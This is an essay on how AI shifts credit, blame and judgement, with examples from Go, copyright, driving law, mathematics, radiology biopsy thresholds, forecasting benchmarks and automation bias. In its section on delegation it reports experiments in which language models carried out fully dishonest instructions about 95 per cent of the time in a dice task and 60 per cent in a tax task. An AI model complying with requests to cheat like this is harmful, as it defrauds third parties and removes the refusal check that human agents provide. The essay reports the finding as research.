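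Danaher and Nyholm's leading example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Building AlphaGo was a great achievement, but its designers cannot claim to have found the winning moves, because the program worked out its own strategies and surprised them. AlphaGo cannot claim credit either. Lee retired in 2019, saying that he would no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player.

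Critics object that an achievement gap in one area need not mean fewer achievements overall. AlphaGo's designers achieved something that had been impossible before, and people whose routine work goes to machines may use the time for something harder. Danaher and Nyholm expect most workers to fare worse, like the warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software. They argue from examples and have no data on the balance of gains and losses, so the question is unsettled. They also limit the worry through their own conditions, since they do not think people earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily difficult. Few people admire an accountant for refusing to use a calculator. An achievement gap matters where the skill was part of what people valued, as in Go.

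### Could the system be part of the performer?

There would be no gap if the system counted as part of the person using it. This idea comes from the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended in 1998. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's account, they first argue that a device someone always carries and uses, such as a calculator, can be part of that person's cognitive processing. They then argue the same for beliefs, using the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, which other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook.

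If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, then perhaps diagnostic software can be part of a doctor's. The software's skill would then be the doctor's, and the doctor would have read the scan. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) describes building "hybrid thinking systems" out of ourselves and other resources as part of human nature.

But the notebook is a poor model for the software. Otto wrote the entries himself and accepted each one at the time, whereas a language model produces sentences its user has never thought. Clark and Chalmers also require that Otto trust what he finds in the notebook more or less automatically. By that condition, a radiologist who accepts every proposal unread has made the software more fully part of their mind than a careful colleague has. The careless doctor would then have the better claim to have read the scan, which cannot be right. The thesis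 may still be a good account of where thinking happens, but it is less useful for deciding who deserves credit, since people give credit partly for the checking that automatic trust leaves out.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for cases between creation a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside resources. One example is a writer who accepts half of a suggested sentence and changes the rest. The term describes the writer's situation well but doesn't settle whose sentence it is.

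### How people assign credit and blame

Ordinary judgements about credit and blame follow the ghostwriter pattern fairly closely. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argued that people who use AI should find credit harder to earn, because they contribute less effort and skill, but can still deserve full blame, because carelessness is enough for blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this argument with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore.

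Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post by hand using information from the internet, uses an ordinary language model, or uses a personalised model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in points from the handwritten version and marks statistically significant differences with an asterisk. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its handwritten condition.

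| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Robin, the study's invented blogger, got less credit in all three countries when using an ordinary model. Using AI did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them, and in Britain it increased the blame, which the researchers had not expected. One American participant explained the blame ratings by saying, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The study tested only this one character, and the researchers collected the data in 2023, when language models were new to most people. Robin also skims the post in every version, so the study does not show how people judge a user who checks the output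 carefully.

The personalised model restored most of the credit. Participants pointed out that the model had learned from Robin's own work, which makes it rather like Otto's notebook. People apparently treat a system as carrying a person's skill if the skill came from that person. This supports a limited version of the extended mind reply, but it does not help the radiologist, whose software learned from other doctors' readings.

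People's judgements also depend on how others describe the system and what it did. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied reactions to AI art after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000. They found that describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed how human-like it seemed to people, and so changed who they thought deserved credit and responsibility. A company can therefore shift some responsibility, at least in the public's eyes, through its choice of words. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered a hacking case involving a person and an AI. When both had a moderate degree of agency, participants put more of the blame on whichever did the hacking.

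### Cheating at one remove

People may behave worse when they can get a result without spelling out how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a simple program do it. They instructed the program by either writing a rule for each number on the die, picking a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

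About 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules for a program to follow, 50 per cent of those who picked examples for it, and only 15 per cent of those who set a dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were much the same. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has only asked for money and can leave the lying to the program, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has composed the lie.

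Part of the fall comes from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so a person who set the dial at random would usually have looked dishonest. But the finding held up when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents, and nobody knows how far the result applies to a manager telling an AI agent to raise profits. Still, the result gives a reason to distrust instructions that name only a goal.

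In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English for a human agent and for a language model. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than the human. When told to cheat fully, three of the four models complied 98 per cent of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79 per cent. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, although they earned more by complying. The researchers then repeated this dice experiment with a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both experiments, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice experiment and 60 per cent in the tax experiment.

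GPT-4 and the other models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The dial results have not dated in the same way, because they concern what people asked for, and the program behind the dial was only a few lines of arithmetic. The human refusals matter to the comparison with staff because staff can refuse an order, as when a ghostwriter will not write a minister's insult. A hospital that replaces doctors with software loses that check unless somebody builds it in.

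Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they handed their decisions to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The temptation to delegate selfish choices also exists with human delegates. The same paper describes an experiment in which people who could choose a human delegate tended to pick the one who would give away least.

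If uncertainty about who performs an act lets people ask for things they would not do themselves, that is a reason to settle who the performer is before the act, as the last step of the argument requires. Putting a name on a form is not enough, because a person who had no real chance to prevent the harm can end up taking the blame for it, a problem known as the moral crumple zone. Three fields have already had to decide what makes someone the performer, and each uses a different test.

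### Driving: who has control

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels depend on how the human and the system divide the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and watching the road. The task excludes choosing the destination, so a taxi passenger who tells the driver where to go is not performing it.

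| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person |
| 1 | shared | person | person |
| 2 | system | person | person |
| 3 | system | system | person, on request |
| 4 | system | system | system, in set conditions |
| 5 | system | system | system, everywhere |

A car may move down a motorway in exactly the same way at Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the person must watch the road throughout and counts as driving even with their hands in their lap, while at Level 3 they may look away until the car signals them to take over. The test is therefore control, meaning who watches the road and responds to it. The standard that defines these levels describes how the work is divided but not who is liable, which is a matter for the law.

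Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to take control of a self-driving car but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives, but is still responsible for things such as insurance. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for whether the car drives safely and legally. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and allows enough time, responsibility for the driving returns to them when that time runs out.

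Parliament named the party that must answer for the driving at each moment, so it did not need to decide whether the car, the company or nobody "drove". This put the last step of the argument into law, and it did not make the answer depend on skill. Driving is a relatively easy case because hardly anyone wants credit for a trip to work. Under the Act, a car does not count as driving itself if somebody must monitor it and be ready to step in immediately, so a company cannot sell a Level 2 system and call its customer a mere user-in-charge.

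### Copyright: who made the creative choices

Copyright depends on who gets credit for a work, and the United States Copyright Office uses a test close to the distinction between extension and replacement. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) separates the use of AI as a tool that assists human creativity from its use as a stand-in for that creativity. An artist who uses AI to remove a lamp post from a photograph keeps the copyright. Someone who only types a prompt gets no copyright in the output, however long the prompt is, because the prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how it is expressed. The Office noted that one prompt can produce many different pictures, and compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice.

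People can still own what they add, such as their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, or the way they arrange and alter AI-generated pieces. In the same month the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker built by choosing regions of an AI picture and regenerating them one after another. The registration covered the selection and arrangement of the pieces.

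The test is hard to apply to AI-generated images. The artist Jason Allen said that he had used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In 2023 the Office refused to register the image unless he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts, although a photographer who takes 624 frames and keeps the best one gets a copyright. The usual reason for treating the two differently goes back to 1884, when a maker of unauthorised copies argued before the Supreme Court that a photograph of Oscar Wilde was only the work of a machine. The Court disagreed because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light. Those choices fix what appears in the picture, which a prompt usually does not. Allen could answer that by his six-hundredth prompt he knew quite well what he would get, as Holtgrave's painter did. Some courts are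 more sympathetic to that answer. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his prompts and settings showed his own intellectual effort.

American courts have since settled only the extreme case, in which no human is named as an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler pointed out that a company can count as the author of work its employees make. The court replied that the law merely treats the employer as the author, and that a human must still have created the work. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Copyright Office and later cases still have to determine how much a human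 must contribute when they do claim authorship.

*Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (UQ SchoolsNet, 2026) describes how Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen compared surveys from 2017/18 and 2024/25. They found that people still see authorship as human, and that this view has changed only slightly since language models arrived.

### Mathematics: who can explain the result

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community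 certified it the next day.

Neither control nor creative choice settles whose proof it is. Alpöge directed the work at the start and Claude did much of it later, so any split of the credit is a matter of judgement. The question of blame hardly arises, because the proof is correct. But a person reading one line a second would need nearly two hundred days without sleep to read its 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines, which appeared on 25 November, would take about a day without sleep, and reading a proof falls far short of understanding it.

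The organisers of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Their experimental rules let authors use AI but limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

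The rules require a person who can explain the proof, regardless of who found it. Yao (2026) defends this standard in general terms in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, arguing that delegated work stays accountable only if someone can explain what they delegated, why the result should count, and how others can challenge it. A manager who approves an elegant market analysis without knowing which assumptions make it plausible fails this standard, even if the analysis is right.

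Some researchers in other fields rely on checking instead. *Isolating the Contributions of Resistance-Ratio Normalization and Humidity Fusion* (2026), a paper about an electronic nose, discloses that Claude wrote analysis code and drafted text, while the researchers built the hardware, checked every reported value and citation, and "take full responsibility" for the content. That suits a paper made of measurements, because readers mainly want to know that the numbers are right. Lean already checks that a proof is correct, so the video has to provide something else.

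Authors could have an AI system coach them for the video, but anyone who learns enough that way to explain a proof well has come to understand it, which is what the committee wanted. The video can identify someone who can answer questions about a paper, but it doesn't show who deserves credit for it. A lecturer who has spent twenty years teaching Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes could make an excellent video about it without having discovered it.

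## What human judgement is, and when a system takes it over

Any choice that rules and predictions leave open requires judgement. Two good radiologists can agree on every fact about a scan and still disagree about whether to do a biopsy, because one is more worried about missing a cancer and the other about harming a healthy patient with a needle. Mathematicians have little left to dispute once a computer has checked a proof, but medical disagreements can rarely be settled that way. Critics of computers have contrasted judgement with calculation, and economists have contrasted it with prediction. Whether a machine could ever judge depends a good deal on which contrast one starts from.

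### Calculation, reckoning and prediction

According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum held that deciding is a computational activity, which can be programmed, while choosing draws on judgement, which can include such things as emotions. In this sense, a program that recommends a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer passes a threshold is deciding, while the person who set the threshold made a choice.

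One of his reasons for refusing to call a computer's decision a judgement was that it is "a logical process which could have only one outcome" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). This is a poor reason. A language model can give different answers to the same question because companies usually run these systems with some randomness, which adds no more judgement than a coin toss would. A good doctor gives the same patient the same advice from one day to the next and is still exercising judgement.

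The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew the line elsewhere. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative intelligence at which computers excel, and he includes deep learning in it. Judgement, for him, is deliberate thinking that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment. Smith's reasoning, according to Hauser's review of his *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, is that people who judge hold their ideas accountable to the world and have a sense of what is at stake, whereas computers, in a phrase he took from the philosopher John Haugeland, "don't give a damn". An early rule-based medical program might have suggested boiling a kidney to clear an infection, which would also kill the patient, and nothing in the program connected the rule to a person who might die.

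Economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb define judgement more narrowly in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, which treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction. Their model has a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgement means working out these payoffs, which takes effort because each possible state must be considered separately. They find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so better predictions make good judgement more valuable. For example, a precise probability of cancer is of little use to a doctor who has not thought about what to do if the patient has cancer and what to do if they don't.

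A machine could judge in the economists' sense if it could work out what outcomes are worth, but to judge in Smith's sense it would also have to care about them. Judgement in ordinary life also includes noticing that something matters. If a patient mentions that her daughter is getting married in three weeks, a good doctor notices that the date matters for scheduling the biopsy, even though the hospital's records have no field for weddings.

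### What a skill contains besides rules

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. His main argument is that if acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, nobody would ever act. A person can consult a rule well or badly, for instance by picking the wrong one, so consulting it intelligently would require consulting another rule first, and the regress would never end. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a rule first.

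Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described how such abilities develop. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he imagined a medical student attending a course on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are making up the rest. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, with their scars and signs of disease, but could not write down what changed. Polanyi later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and philosophers call the knowledge we cannot tell *tacit knowledge*. A *knowledge skill*, a trained ability to work with knowledge, such as diagnosing or drafting, relies heavily on tacit knowledge, so reading a textbook is not enough to become a radiologist.

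Some writers conclude that machines cannot have such skills. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify, and that if anyone could codify these abilities, they would probably be in the software already. Their main example is a military targeting system, which may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss the reasons not to attack.

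The inference worked well against the programs Ryle and Polanyi could have known, which did only what someone had written into them. But software that learns from examples can pick up patterns no programmer stated from thousands of labelled scans, which is roughly how Polanyi's student learned. A machine may therefore still be able to acquire a skill that resists codification. Wood and Rebera's argument is stronger on what the examples leave out. Cases in which a lawful target should be spared are rare, and people disagree about them, so a system may be trained on few of them, and the judgements in those few may conflict.

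### One scan and two thresholds

Writing the biopsy decision as a short calculation makes it easier to see where the judgement lies. Let *p* be the probability that the spot is cancer. Let C_FP be how much worse off a healthy patient is after a needless biopsy (a false alarm). Let C_FN be how much worse off a patient with cancer is without the biopsy than with it (a miss).

A biopsy does harm only if the spot is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the spot alone does harm only if it is cancer, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when

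*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the software reports *p* = 0.10 for two patients with identical scans. The first is fifty and otherwise healthy, and she and her doctor think a missed cancer would be 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The second is the frail patient of eighty-four. A needle could collapse her lung, and a slow tumour might never trouble her, so a miss seems only 5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The table counts the harm of one false alarm as 1.

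| | Miss 20 times as bad | Miss 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a biopsy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of leaving the spot alone | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for *p* | 1/21, about 0.048 | 1/6, about 0.167 |
| Better choice at *p* = 0.10 | biopsy | no biopsy |

The two patients get opposite advice from the same prediction. At *p* = 0.10 the break-even ratio is 9, so they disagree only about whether a miss is more or less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a more accurate scanner would not settle that.

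Suppose the software prints only the word "biopsy" for both scans. Its threshold must lie below 0.10, so it treats a miss as more than nine times as bad as a false alarm for every patient, including the one of eighty-four. Somebody chose that weighing before either patient arrived. The makers of Matthias's cancer software did so on purpose, but makers can also do it without noticing. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5, a common default, has assumed that a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, which hardly any patient would accept. If the company trained the software to copy past referrals, the weighing is some average of what earlier doctors thought about earlier patients. In all these cases the judgement has moved from the doctor and the patient to the maker, and the doctor cannot tell from the word "biopsy" how the two errors were weighed.

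Software that reports the probability leaves most, but never all, of the weighing to the doctor. Even in arrangement B, someone set the threshold for how suspicious a region must look before the software marks it with a box.

The sum simplifies the decision in two ways. It leaves out a third option, recommending another scan in three months, which has its own expected cost. It also treats the cost terms as purely matters of value, but they depend partly on facts that software could estimate better than a doctor can, such as how often a needle collapses a lung and how fast such tumours grow in people over eighty. Once those facts are known, the remaining question is how much this patient minds each outcome.

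### Which part of the work the machine does

A standard way for engineers to describe such arrangements comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The scale for the decision stage has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At the middle levels it suggests one option, or carries that option out if the person approves. At higher levels it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, or acts and then informs the person. At the highest level it acts and ignores the person.

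The four scan arrangements fit into the scheme as follows. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did not rate these cases, and the entries are rough.

| Arrangement | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better screen | low | none | none | none |
| B: marked regions | medium | low | none | none |
| C: proposed diagnosis | high | high | medium | none |
| D: software issues the report | high | high | high | high for the report, none for the biopsy |
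| D, with an agent that also books the biopsy | high | high | high | high |

The scheme is useful mainly because it divides automation into stages rather than treating it as a single quantity. It also shows that the step from one stage to the next can be small. Software that prints "0.10" has automated the analysis. If an engineer adds one line that compares 0.10 with a threshold and prints "biopsy", the software automates the decision too. Wood and Rebera suggest, though not in these terms, a reason to automate the earlier stages heavily. They treat judgement as a finite resource, so a radiologist who has not spent the morning looking for spots has more of it left for deciding what to do about them.

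The scheme's levels describe the equipment, so they cannot distinguish between the two radiologists in arrangement C, the one who studied the image first and the one who glanced at it and signed. The second radiologist moved the decision several points up the scale by hurrying.

### A test of replacement

A system has replaced a person's judgement if the outcome would have been the same had the person judged differently. Otherwise, the person's judgement helps to explain the outcome, however much the software contributed.

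The careful radiologist passes the test because she judged the spot malignant and would have reported an old scar had she judged it to be one. Her hurried colleague formed no view of the spot, though he might claim to pass because he was free to reject the proposal and would have done so had he disagreed. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the power to make a decision, which comes from a person's position and authority, from the ability to make it. Many people would be able to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. The hurried radiologist had both the power and the ability but used neither. The test should therefore count him as replaced, provided it is understood to ask about a judgement the person actually made.

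A system can also replace the judgement of someone who works carefully. Suppose a hospital sends every patient with a flagged scan for biopsy, whatever the radiologist writes. A conscientious radiologist studies a flagged scan, agrees with the software and signs. Her work feels the same to her as it would if her opinion counted, but the biopsy would have gone ahead even if she had disagreed. The hospital's managers and the software's maker made that decision between them.

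Whether a person is exercising judgement can vary within a single scan. A radiologist who looks only inside the boxes the software draws may judge the boxed spot but not the rest of the lung. If three doctors vote unanimously for a biopsy, no single vote changed the result, but the doctors still exercised judgement, so it makes sense to ask whether the panel as a whole judged.

Nobody can observe what would have happened with one particular scan, but a hospital could estimate it over many scans by planting wrong proposals and counting how often the final report is still right. Experiments on how people respond to advice have used much the same method. Failing the test is not necessarily bad. Moor imagined a future in which computer-driven cars killed far fewer people and accidents rose sharply whenever humans took over. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing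 the override, which would make passengers safer even though their judgement no longer affected the driving.

### Can a machine judge?

Wood and Rebera hold that machines do not decide or choose, but only "execute processes". In 1979, Moor answered a similar objection by pointing to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which examined its available moves, scored the resulting positions and picked a move. It also adjusted its scoring through play until it beat a champion. Moor argued that using a polynomial to score positions did not stop this from being decision making, since a person could play the same way, only more slowly.

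He was more interested in how good such decisions could be, which he thought was an empirical question, and he proposed two ways of answering it. Some decisions have clear standards, such as which horse to back. For these, the record of results is enough to judge them, and a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. Others have fuzzy standards, such as what grade to give an essay, and for these one has to examine the reasons. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics and could explain its advice by citing its rules. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

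Forecasting has clear standards, since the event either happens or it doesn't. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten. But on 5 September a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

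These results weaken two arguments for a lasting human advantage. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say that people know the limits of their competence better than language models do, and cite research in which the models were highly confident whether or not they were right. Forecasting contests penalize overconfidence, so the best bots must have largely overcome it. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still thinks that language models lack the tacit sense of how things tend to go that comes from living. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he concludes that this matters less than he had supposed, because people often use intuition as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and a bot can do a week of research in half an hour.

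Decisions need slightly different questions from the ones in these contests. A doctor considering a biopsy wants to compare what will happen if the patient has it with what will happen if the patient waits. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when researchers tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best humans.

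*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose which experiment to run next, which is closer to what people usually mean by judgement. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test described experiments in words, and the same second AI system always wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. Models and experts had up to 40 hours of computing time. A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40.

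Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, mostly salary. Since December 2025, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The human experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated a run.

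The models also did worse without a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested fell to roughly half their usual efficiency. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the human experts never tried the hidden version, so their efficiency might have fallen just as far. But research outside a benchmark is usually more like the hidden version, because nobody gives the researcher a score to raise.

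TasteVal also did not test the ability to choose problems worth working on, which Jaffe and Sherburn themselves count as part of research taste. That ability may keep its value longest. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model tools that replace the skill of carrying out work. In their model, such tools always complement "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise that a process is worth starting or improving, but may or may not make other kinds of judgement more valuable.

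### What accuracy leaves open

In the biopsy calculation, the 2026 results are relevant to *p* and to the factual part of the harm from each error, but not to whether a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm or 5. Forecasting sites reward forecasters for predicting an election correctly, regardless of which result would be better, and in TasteVal the score to maximise was given in the problem.

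These results don't refute Smith's claim that AI as currently conceived comes nowhere near judgement, because he made ethical commitment part of the definition. Software that outperformed every radiologist for ten years would still only be reckoning. But a claim that rests on this definition gives no reason to expect worse decisions from a machine. Smith's more useful prediction is that systems without a stake in the world will make mistakes like the boiled kidney. The record of the last two years counts against that prediction, at least where mistakes show up quickly. Hauser adds that people can lack judgement too, and that humans were racist and sexist long before algorithms were.

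Weizenbaum allowed that computers might sometimes decide correctly, but objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied that this confuses being an outsider with being incompetent. A foreign doctor may treat a village better than anyone born there, and a computer that has never had an infection may know a great deal about treating them. Moor's reply is convincing about diagnosis, but not about weighing outcomes, because the patient is the authority on what she minds.

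Moor accepted a version of that limit, concluding that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people seldom change their basic goals. It seems to restrict them more than he expected. In the biopsy case, both patients want to live and neither wants to suffer, but they rank the two differently, and the ranking can change with age, illness or a wedding in three weeks.

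A system could learn to predict how a patient would rank her options. With enough records of what similar patients chose, it might do this more accurately than a rushed doctor. The prediction would be useful to the doctor before the conversation with the patient. But if the hospital acts on the prediction and skips the conversation, the system has replaced the patient's judgement, because the decision would have been the same even if she had wanted something else.

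Moor also worried that nobody can sue a computer, so people remain responsible for asking how competent it is and how anyone has shown this. A bot that is wrong about an election loses points, but a biopsy needle can collapse the lung of an 84-year-old woman who had no cancer, and her family will want to know who thought the risk was worth taking. If the software prints only "biopsy", the person who weighed that risk may be an engineer who set a threshold two years earlier and knew nothing about her.

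## How advice becomes the decision

Software that prints "biopsy" officially only advises the radiologist, who may overrule it at any time but may do so too rarely to make a difference. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output in place of one's own assessment, and it is often sensible. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have prompted doubt. A hospital can end up in arrangement D this way, with software issuing the reports in practice, without anyone choosing it.

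### Why people go along with the machine

A doctor who reads the proposal first may see the scan differently. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer *anchoring*. After reading "probably malignant", a doctor looks for signs of cancer and can find them even in a harmless spot, since many have a ragged edge somewhere. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others, in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

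Following the software's advice can also be reasonable. Suppose the software is right about 90 per cent of scans and a radiologist working alone is right about 80 per cent. Suppose the answer is always yes or no, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 scans they will disagree about 26 times. The software will be right in 18 of those cases and the radiologist in 8. A radiologist who knows only that they disagree should therefore side with the software, and if she always does, her opinion never affects a report. To improve on the software, she has to be able to tell the 8 cases where she is right from the 18 where she is wrong.

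Disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. A radiologist can accept a proposal with one click, but may have to write a reason for overruling it. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. If writing a reason took two minutes, a radiologist who overruled 20 of 100 proposals would add 40 minutes to less than five hours of reading.

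Blame is also uneven. A doctor who overrules a correct proposal is wrong alone, and the file shows that she was warned, whereas one who accepts a wrong proposal makes the same mistake as the software. This pressure is hard to measure in an experiment because no inquiry follows. Agarwal and colleagues tested one version of it, the idea that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimate of disease but not to lower it. The data did not fit this idea, since radiologists lowered their estimates when the software gave a very low probability. However, the experiment used the cases of past patients, so nobody could have sued.

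### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and careful thought. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as long division, and keeps control of the reasoning. This contrast is close to the difference between replacement and extension, applied to a single answer.

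Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot beside each question and then type any answer they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

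In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 people with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent of the time. Their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the people without AI, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

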